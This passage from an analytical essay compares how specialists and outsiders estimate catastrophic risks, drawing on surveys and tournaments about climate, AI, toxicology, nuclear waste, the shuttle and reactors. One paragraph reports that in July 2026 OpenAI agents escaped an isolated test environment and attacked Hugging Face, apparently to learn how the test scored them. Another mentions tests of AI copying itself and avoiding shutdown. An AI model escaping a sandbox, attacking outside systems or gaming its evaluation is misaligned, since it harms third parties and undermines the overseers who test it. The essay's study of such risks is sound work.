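| Total | | | 0.048% |

This estimate does not list heat and hunger as separate causes. It includes climate change only as something that makes other disasters more likely or harder to survive, so counting it separately in a risk budget would count the same deaths twice. A climate researcher who includes these indirect effects could honestly give a much higher figure than someone who leaves them out.

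Most of the superforecasters thought the direct routes were very unlikely. One argued that large areas would become deadly to mammals only with more than 6 °C of warming, which the most likely emissions would not cause even by 2300. Others pointed out that people already live in a wide range of climates and that the warming would be uneven, leaving places to retreat to. The more worried superforecasters described a cascade of collapsing ecosystems, or large releases of methane from thawing permafrost and the seabed that would raise temperatures far above the projections. One thought that 5 °C of warming was quite plausible even with moderate emissions, and that it could start a mass extinction like the five largest in the fossil record.

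Several superforecasters who dismissed extinction were still alarmed about climate change. Good Judgment reports that they saw the collapse of societies as a more serious possibility, and that one called climate change perhaps the greatest challenge of the next 80 years. A climate scientist who talks about catastrophe may mean something like societal collapse, and the superforecasters' tiny extinction figures would not contradict that.

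### The charge of understatement

Some scholars accuse climate scientists of underrating the danger. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in a 2013 article that these scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared past projections with what followed and found that scientists had more often underestimated than overestimated changes such as rising seas. They argue that science rewards restraint and scepticism, so a researcher risks more by sounding dramatic than by predicting too little.

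A survey of sea-level experts is consistent with this. RealClimate (2013), a blog by climate scientists, reports that Horton, Rahmstorf and colleagues asked the experts for the rise by 2100 that the sea would have only a 5% chance of exceeding under heavy emissions. About half gave 1.5 metres or more, and 27% gave at least 2 metres. That year's IPCC report put the top of its "likely" range at just under 1 metre. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the IPCC allowed a greater chance that the sea would rise above its range, which alone would make its figure lower.

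According to RealClimate, experts had become more pessimistic in the preceding years as they learned more about how ice sheets move. One upward revision does not prove that the old estimates were biased, because new evidence moves even unbiased estimates up or down. A long series of upward revisions would be more suspicious, since forecasters who notice the pattern should raise their estimates before the next study appears.

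Climate scientists also disagree among themselves. James Hansen, one of the first scientists to warn the US Congress about global warming, and his colleagues argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 4 to 5 °C, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C. Other prominent climate scientists have criticized this work, and Hansen's team complains that these critics attacked the researchers and ignored the science. If his team is right, the usual projections understate the long-run warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide by 25 to 40%.

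Climate scientists could be cautious as a profession and still appear alarmed in public. RealClimate observes that the media often choose which experts to quote to suit their own needs, and a calm scientist makes a duller story. An IPCC report, by contrast, needs wording that a large group of authors can accept, which discourages dramatic claims. People who follow the news and people who read the reports could therefore reach opposite conclusions about climate scientists' bias, and neither group would have learned what the typical climate scientist thinks.

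## Artificial intelligence: specialists and outsiders

In climate surveys, the gap changed direction depending on whether natural scientists or economists counted as the specialists. AI has a similar problem, because two groups could claim to be the specialists on an AI catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers build AI systems and know best how they work, while safety researchers study how the systems might do great harm.

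The first two rows of the table below come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together people who disagreed about AI. The next two come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine-learning researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) restates the 2023 answers, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report from Portfolio, gives the later ones. The last row is a YouGov poll described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

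| Group | Date of answers | People | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists worried about AI | Spring 2023 | 11 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median 20% |
| Sceptics, mostly superforecasters | Spring 2023 | 11 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| Machine-learning researchers | October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any date | Median 5% |
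| Machine-learning researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any date | Median 10% |
| US adults | October 2025 | 1,770 | AI destroys humanity | 53% call it somewhat or very likely |

Only the poll of the public is at all recent. The other answers predate 2025, which makes them old for a field that changes this fast.

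The gap depends heavily on which specialists are compared with outsiders. The tournament's superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The worried specialists' estimate is about 53 times as high, the machine-learning researchers' is 13 or 26 times as high (depending on the year), and the tournament's own AI specialists' is about 8 times as high. These ratios are rough, because permanent disempowerment is a wider outcome than extinction. The 53-fold ratio is also large because the institute picked those specialists for being worried.

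### Researchers who publish on machine learning

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. In the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". By 2023 the survey also had three questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and each respondent received one at random. One asked about future AI advances in general, another added a limit of 100 years, and the third asked only about humans' inability to control advanced AI.

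According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 medians were 5% for the first two questions and 10% for the one about control. The control figure shouldn't be the highest, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity. Perhaps respondents rated it higher because naming a particular danger makes it easier to imagine. This twofold difference is small compared with the gap between these researchers and superforecasters, but it is as large as the change in the median between 2023 and 2024.

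That change was probably smaller than it looks. On the general question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean only rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers seem to prefer round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share who answer 10% or more moves from just under half to just over half. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, gives that share as between 41% and 51%, depending on the question. In the fourth survey it was 51% for the three questions together.

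The researchers also disagree widely with one another. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in December 2024 a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 25, about three times the factor separating the tournament's AI specialists from its superforecasters. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A median of 5% or 10% therefore does not describe a view that most of the field shares.

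There is other evidence that the answers are unreliable. Portfolio reports that researchers in the fourth survey gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042. Asked instead when all occupations could be automated, they gave 2098. High-level machine intelligence would do every task better and more cheaply than a person, so it could presumably do every job, and the 56-year gap is hard to explain. AI Impacts itself says its respondents' predictions are inconsistent and most of them must be fairly inaccurate.

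Some critics suspect that people write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In the tournament, members of the public gave vastly lower figures for extinction when the organisers asked for odds instead of a percentage. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its results, because a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1. It would also be odd for 5% to be such a slip when so many people gave 10% or 50%. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has tested them by asking machine-learning researchers for odds.

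### Who answered, and who knew the arguments

For the fourth survey, AI Impacts wrote to researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected that many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk and may never have opened the survey.

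With so few replies, even a moderate difference between respondents and nonrespondents would change the results. If nonrespondents to the fourth survey were half as likely as respondents to put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28% (0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 25.5%), and the median would fall below 10%.

AI Impacts replies that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would mention extinction. It adds that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, which suggests that the extinction questions drove few people away. It also argues that safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample, because only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

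The best reply is that respondents who said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Those answers meant that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, so prior alarm is unlikely to have led these people to fill in the questionnaire. Researchers who find the whole subject silly may still have stayed away. AI Impacts knows of a few who declined because of their opinions, but thinks they are too few to matter.

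This result seems to conflict with a smaller study. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety. Those least familiar with these ideas were the least concerned about catastrophic risk.

The two findings can both be right. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to smarter-than-human machines, while Field looked at whether they knew the concepts that safety researchers use. A researcher can think about the subject for years without reading that literature. Groups with different views can also have the same median when many people give the same round number. AI Impacts reports "somewhat higher" figures from respondents who had thought about the subject a lot.

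If people familiar with AI safety arguments are more worried about AI, learning the arguments may have worried them, or they may have looked the arguments up because they were already worried. Surveying each person only once can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to teach the arguments to a randomly chosen group of machine-learning experts, then compare their risk estimates with those of the other experts.

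The sample also probably includes too few of the people who work on the most advanced systems, because AI Impacts takes its names from venues where leading AI companies publish less and less. This gap could matter more over time. Anyone who considers those people the real specialists will learn little about them from this survey.

Researchers can also give extinction a substantial probability without worrying about it much. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme reason for concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. People who worked on AI because they feared extinction would probably have ranked these two concerns the other way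 round.

### The public

Members of the public, who are also outsiders, often seem more worried than machine-learning researchers. In the YouGov poll, 53% of US adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for people to control. Nobody knows what probability respondents meant by "somewhat likely". If they meant at least 25%, then 53% of US adults put the risk that high, compared with 26% of the researchers in AI Impacts' fourth survey.

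The Pew Research Center compared AI experts and US adults directly in 2025, though not on catastrophe. According to Portfolio, 56% of the experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The other 83% could easily include people who fear losing a job to AI and people who expect no great effect either way. The comparison therefore shows that AI experts are more optimistic in general, but it can't be used to calculate a gap ratio for extinction.

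Experts expect more powerful AI than the public does, and a better result from it, so the public's worry does not seem to come from expecting faster progress. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys both groups, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

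The two groups also differ on how fast AI should develop. Machine-learning researchers were evenly divided in December 2024: 34% would have been most optimistic about the next five years if progress were faster than at present, 34% if it were slower, and 29% if it kept its current pace. Americans want to slow development but not stop it, according to a September 2026 poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

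Worried safety specialists rate the risk far higher than superforecasters do, but machine-learning researchers seem to rate it lower than the public does. Although the public's answers depend too much on wording to be very useful as estimates, these polls are some evidence against the claim that people who work in AI rate its danger higher than everyone else does.

### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

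The tournament covered many subjects and left participants little time for each. For *Roots of Disagreement*, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks in April and May 2023 to discuss only AI risk. All eleven people in the "concerned" camp were specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had referred them. The "sceptic" camp had nine superforecasters and two specialists.

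The researchers defined an existential catastrophe more strictly than Ord does, as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below 1 million. The concerned camp's high estimate therefore can't come from counting milder disasters.

The median concerned participant put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% at the start of the project and 20% at the end. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small movement was partly due to events outside the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

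The institute found moderate evidence that the disagreement was not due to a lack of effort or to the two sides misunderstanding each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each camp could summarize the other's arguments well. If the sceptics' doubts came from ignorance, one would not expect them to have spent more time than the concerned participants.

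The camps may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of participants, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

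An example from the project helps explain why even a good question narrows the disagreement so little. A concerned participant starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. A sceptic starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some alarming event, which would raise their estimate to 3.4%. Without it, their estimate falls to 0.4%. If both events happened, the two people would nearly agree. But each thinks their own event is unlikely, and if neither happens, they end up slightly further apart.

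In July 2026, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, mainly to learn how the test scored them. This may not satisfy the terms of the METR question, since breaking into a company is not the same as self-replication or avoiding shutdown. But it resembles the demonstrations the sceptics had asked for, and it is the kind of real behaviour that some of them said would persuade them more than theory.

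The camps also started with different assumptions. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants began with the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being right, for example, the whole argument has about a 33% chance. A sceptic who gives each step 30% gets 0.2%, without rejecting any step outright.

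Both camps said they would take it as strong evidence if their peers changed their minds by 2030. This might be sensible, because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new information has appeared. But it also means the eleven estimates in each camp are less independent than they look, since people who follow each other's views can share an error.

### How much depends on timing

The camps agreed most when they forecast further ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely it was that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or reduce average well-being to less than 4 out of 10. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%, a ratio of 1.3, compared with about 170 for an existential catastrophe by 2100.

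Some of that agreement arises because the question included disasters that humanity would survive. It also covered a longer period, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. But the sceptics clearly don't think AI is harmless, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If their 30% were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, almost twenty times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then. They must expect most of the harm to come later, or to stop short of ending civilization, or both.

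Both camps expected powerful AI to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned camp gave 88%. The two camps disagreed about what would follow. The institute asked them when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answer was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people.

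The 2022 tournament also indicates how much timing matters. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, which rose to about 1% when they assumed that general AI would exist by 2070. The AI specialists gave 3% without that assumption, almost 8 times the superforecasters' first figure. If the specialists had made the same assumption and stayed at 3%, their estimate would still be 3 times as high as the superforecasters', and if they had raised it, the ratio would be larger. Different expectations about when general AI will arrive could therefore explain a factor of about 2.6 at most. The rest of the gap has to come from different views of what general AI would do and how well society would respond.

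By their own stated reasoning, superforecasters who have become convinced since 2022 that general AI will arrive soon would therefore put the risk at about 1%, rather than adopt the specialists' figure.

### Do experts on one AI risk inflate that risk?

AI specialists study different dangers, so researchers can test for own-field bias within AI, as the 2024 nuclear survey did with regional rivalries. Someone who studies AI-enabled cyberattacks, for example, is an outsider on job losses from AI.

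Saeri, Graham and colleagues came close to running this test in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Late in 2025 they questioned 272 AI experts from 37 countries over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included people from universities, national governments, large companies and the AI safety institutes of Britain and South Korea. The experts considered 24 risks, including AI-enabled weapons, false information, loss of privacy and growing inequality.

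The experts rated a risk's severity only if they considered themselves knowledgeable about it, so the study can't show whether they gave higher ratings than outsiders would have. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts "may have particularly heightened levels of concern" about their own areas.

Their study contains one indirect clue. Experts from all specialities chose the three risks that concerned them most, while the severity ratings for each risk came from people who knew the subject. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth out of 24 in the vote but only 20th for severity. If the experts on this risk had exaggerated its danger more than other experts exaggerated theirs, it would more likely have ranked higher for severity than in the vote. But the two rankings need not match, because a person can reasonably worry most about a harm that is common and fairly mild. Like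 the nuclear test, the comparison also can't detect an exaggeration that all the groups share.

Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check whether weapons experts, for example, chose weapons as a top concern more often than other experts did. Even a clear difference could come from a selection effect, though. The votes were fairly dispersed. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, compared with 12.5% for each risk if the votes had been spread evenly.

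Assuming no new safeguards, experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. These probabilities look very high next to the tournament's, but they also cover much smaller harms. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally grave damage to institutions. The tournament's threshold was 800 times as many deaths, and $100 billion could be lost without anyone dying. In a pilot test, the researchers had to raise the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already caused more damage than that each year.

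### Surveys from late 2026

Public alarm about AI rose in the summer and autumn of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of gambling with people's lives. Several surveys have appeared since, but all are small or unrepresentative.

The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 51% gave 10% or more, so the comparison gives no sign that the events of 2026 had made researchers more worried. But the two surveys asked different questions, and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

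Of the same researchers, 48.5% expected AI to have a fairly good or very good effect on humanity in the long run, and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A researcher can think AI will probably go well and still see a 10% risk of catastrophe. The researchers most often named malicious use by people as the main danger over the next ten years.

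The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some saw very little evidence for such a catastrophe, while others thought nobody knew enough to give a number. The highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. A definition of AI specialist that excluded mathematicians would have removed these estimates from the survey.

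The people closest to the most advanced systems are still the hardest to survey. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade says the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews therefore show that some insiders hold such views, but not what the typical insider thinks.

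Repeated panels will be more useful than any of these, because they can follow the same groups over time. In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the chance of AI killing at least 10% of the world's population, the threshold for a catastrophe. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls the institute's surveys the best attempt its writer knows of to answer whether AI will kill everyone. It concludes that AI probably won't, but that the odds are worryingly high.

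Polling large language models adds almost no new evidence. In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 models, and their median answer was 10%. Their answers varied far less than those of human researchers, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%. About 18% of their explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. Treating their 10% as a separate estimate would mean counting some of the same surveys twice.

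## Fields whose specialists rate the hazard lower than outsiders do

Surveys have found that toxicologists are less afraid of chemicals than the public is, and physicists less afraid of nuclear waste, so specialists do not always rate their own hazard higher than outsiders do. These hazards are far smaller than a catastrophe. The surveys also mostly asked for ratings such as "high risk", so they don't show how many times lower the specialists' estimates were. The space programme and the nuclear industry did estimate probabilities, which can be compared with their later accident records.

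### Toxicologists and chemicals

*Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarizes a 1992 survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The two groups differed most over dose. Toxicologists hold that any substance can be harmful in a large enough amount, while the public tended to see a chemical as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of the Portland residents recognized that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. 30% of the public did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million was too small to worry about. If all of the roughly 340 million Americans ran that risk, about 34 would get cancer from it.

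The same pattern appeared in Canada. In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues compared 150 toxicologists (of 490 who received the questionnaire) with 1,506 members of the public. For 36 of the 38 hazards, the public was more likely than the toxicologists to call it a "high risk".

That is a clear counterexample to "every", though less damaging than it looks. The list included crime and high-voltage power lines, which lie outside toxicology, and toxicologists rated nearly everything on it lower than the public did. Toxicologists who rated one hazard high also tended to rate the others high, even when the hazards had little in common. So the gap may partly reflect how much toxicologists worry in general, much as general pessimism may explain part of the gap in the 2022 tournament.

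Whether specialists rate a hazard lower than outsiders do also depends on which outsiders they are compared with. Nuclear specialists in the 2024 survey were more worried than superforecasters but less worried than the public. The public also seems more worried about AI than machine-learning researchers are. Toxicologists may look different from nuclear specialists mainly because researchers compared them with the public and never asked superforecasters about chemicals.

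A comparison among toxicologists avoids this problem. Both surveys asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans.

| Group | Agreed, USA | Agreed, Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicologists in industry | 22% | 42.1% |
| Toxicologists in universities | 48.9% | 58.3% |
| Toxicologists in government | 52.7% | 56.4% |
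| Members of the public | – | 82.3% |

In the Canadian survey, 68.2% of industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, about the same share as in universities and government. When the question was about cancer in animals, agreement was 26 points lower among industry toxicologists, 13 points lower among academics and 12 points lower among government employees. Toxicologists can have good scientific reasons to treat cancer differently, but it is not obvious why those reasons should persuade people in industry more than their colleagues elsewhere.

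Slovic and colleagues warn that the Canadian groups were small and did different work. For example, academics did more research and people in industry did more product testing. *Evaluating chemical risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1997) again found, this time in Britain, that toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities. Chance is unlikely to explain the same pattern in three countries, but the differences in work still could.

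### Scientists and nuclear waste

In 1990 a team at the University of New Mexico surveyed five groups in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues) gives the share of each group who saw "extreme risk" or "a lot of risk" at each stage of handling the waste. Two of the stages are shown here.

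| Group | People | Transporting waste | Storing it permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club members | 947 | 71.1% | 69.4% |
| Members of the public | 1,098 | 65.4% | 56.0% |
| Members of business associations | 821 | 37.0% | 35.0% |
| Scientists | 1,011 | 28.1% | 25.2% |
| State legislators | 98 | 26.6% | 27.3% |

The public was more than twice as likely as the scientists to see a serious risk from nuclear waste. But state legislators gave almost the same answers as the scientists, and business people gave similar ones, so people without scientific training can also have little concern about nuclear waste. Most of the scientists were not specialists in it either. They belonged to the physics, biology, geology, chemistry, medicine and engineering sections of a national scientific association.

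Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also tried to separate concern about nuclear waste from general worry. They asked scientists and the public to rate, from 1 to 10, how critical it was for government to reduce the risk from radioactive waste and from six other hazards, including handguns and downhill skiing. The public scored the waste 8.45 and the scientists 7.66, a gap of 0.79. The gap was still 0.70 after the researchers subtracted each person's average score for the other hazards, so general worry explains little of it. But the ratings measured the perceived need for government action, which can depend on a person's politics as well as their view of the danger.

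Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, analysed the answers of 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same sample. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. As with climate damage, each side could claim to be the specialists, since physicists know more about the radiation and the container, and biologists more about what happens to someone exposed to a leak.

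Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government also tended to see greater risks than business consultants and scientists at federal organisations or private research laboratories. Federal organisations ran much of the nuclear programme in those two states, so this resembles the split by employer among toxicologists.

### Rowe and Wright's objection

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. They criticized the studies for comparing groups that differed in much more than expertise. The experts were probably older, better educated and more often male, and all of these traits are associated with different risk ratings regardless of what a person knows about the hazard. Among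 the Canadian toxicologists, 76.7% were men, and the women tended to give higher ratings.

Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, tried to remove these differences. They compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots, who had flown an average of 2,412 hours, with 28 trainees, who had averaged 55. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. Each rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The experienced pilots rated five of them significantly less risky than the trainees did, and none significantly more risky. Their average rating for electrical system failures was 29.6, compared with 49.8 for the trainees.

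The experienced pilots' ratings also matched the true frequencies of the incidents better than the trainees' did. Expertise can therefore make a person's estimate of a hazard both lower and more accurate. However, the pilots were about 11 years older than the trainees, and age may account for some of the difference.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments of risk*, asked students and insurance underwriters, who assess risks for a living, how likely people were to die from various causes. The underwriters were only slightly more accurate than the students, and both groups overestimated the risks. Specialists can evidently be more accurate than outsiders and still overrate the hazard.

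It is hard to dispute that toxicologists gave lower ratings than the public on 36 of 38 items, but Rowe and Wright's objection means nobody can say how much of that gap comes from knowing toxicology. The differences between employers are less open to this objection because the people compared have similar training, although Slovic and colleagues' warning about the different work still applies.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, argue that people learn to judge probabilities well when they have relevant data and find out how their forecasts turned out. Weather forecasters have both, and their forecasts are good. Exposure alone is not enough, since blackjack dealers who had seen thousands of hands were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands occur. If this is right, neither side in a dispute about extinction has had the practice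 that would make its numbers reliable.

### The space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

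The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, or about one per 68 flights. The chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights was about 24% if the engineers were right and about 1 in 1.1 million if the managers were.

This comparison is a little unfair to the managers, because Feynman collected the engineers' views after Challenger, when anyone would have been more pessimistic. But even without Challenger and the 24 flights before it, the record favours the engineers' figure by more than 300 to 1. One loss in the remaining 110 flights had a 37% chance under their figure and a 0.11% chance under the managers'. Almost no other dispute over rare disasters has been settled so clearly. It took only 110 further flights because the two estimates were a thousandfold apart and the engineers' was high enough to test.

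Evidence supported the engineers from the start. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

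Estimates for the main engines alone varied just as much. Managers again said 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. The consultant's estimate was the highest and fits the shuttle's record worst. The main engines caused neither loss, and the chance of 135 flights without a loss caused by them was 7% to 26% under the consultant's estimate, 64% under Marshall's and 99% under Rocketdyne's. But NASA kept improving the engines, so the consultant may have been closer to the truth about the engines of 1986.

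### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was an early attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear power from the ways a plant could fail. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the team, which put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Critics thought the study made reactors look safer than they were, and the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. According to the NRC, the group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study greatly understated how uncertain they were. Lewis repeated this in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. The campaign group WISE International quotes the NRC as responding that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall accident risk as reliable.

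In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident embarrassed defenders of Rasmussen's study, which had put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, but half a century of operation barely distinguishes that rate from one ten times higher. American power reactors have run for very roughly 5,000 reactor-years since 1975, with no other core melt. At Rasmussen's rate, the expected number of melts over that period is 0.25 and the chance of exactly one is 19%. At ten times that rate, the expected number is 2.5 and the chance of exactly one is 21%.

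The worldwide record fits the study's estimate less well. Reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the same rate would imply one accident. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents was about 8%. But Rasmussen's team had analysed American plants, and Chernobyl's design was very different.

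Some reviewers thought that the study had overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on critiques by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high, and at most about 4 times too low. If those factors apply to core melts, the chance of a single American melt was about 2% under the most likely correction and 37% in the worst case.

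### People who run a technology and people who study its failure

These cases suggest that an expert's estimate depends on their job as well as their field. People who build or run a technology may rate its dangers lower than people who study how it fails. Industry toxicologists and NASA's managers fit this pattern. Income and career are possible reasons, but experience can have the same effect on its own. Feynman found that NASA often accepted a known fault because earlier flights had survived it. The Turkish pilots with more flying hours were more willing to choose the risky option in hypothetical scenarios, which Thomson and colleagues think may come from overconfidence.

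Still, the evidence for the distinction is only moderate. The surveys agree on the direction, but the differences between employers are modest and could come from the kind of work people do. The one very large difference comes from NASA, where the engineers who worked on the shuttle were more alarmed than the managers. The two groups were divided by responsibility for the programme and its launch schedule rather than by involvement in building the shuttle.

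The Reactor Safety Study does not fit the distinction neatly either. Rasmussen's team studied failure professionally, so we would expect a high estimate from them, but the study's best-known critics thought the estimate was too low. Virologists are also hard to classify. They work with dangerous viruses, but in the laboratory trial on AI and novices they overestimated what novices could do by more than the superforecasters did.

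AI better fits the idea that studying a hazard leads people to rate it higher. The specialists in *Roots of Disagreement* rated AI risk higher than machine-learning researchers did. But the organisers chose those specialists because they were already worried, so the comparison can't show that studying AI's failures made them worried.

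## Why specialists and outsiders differ: selection, knowledge or bias

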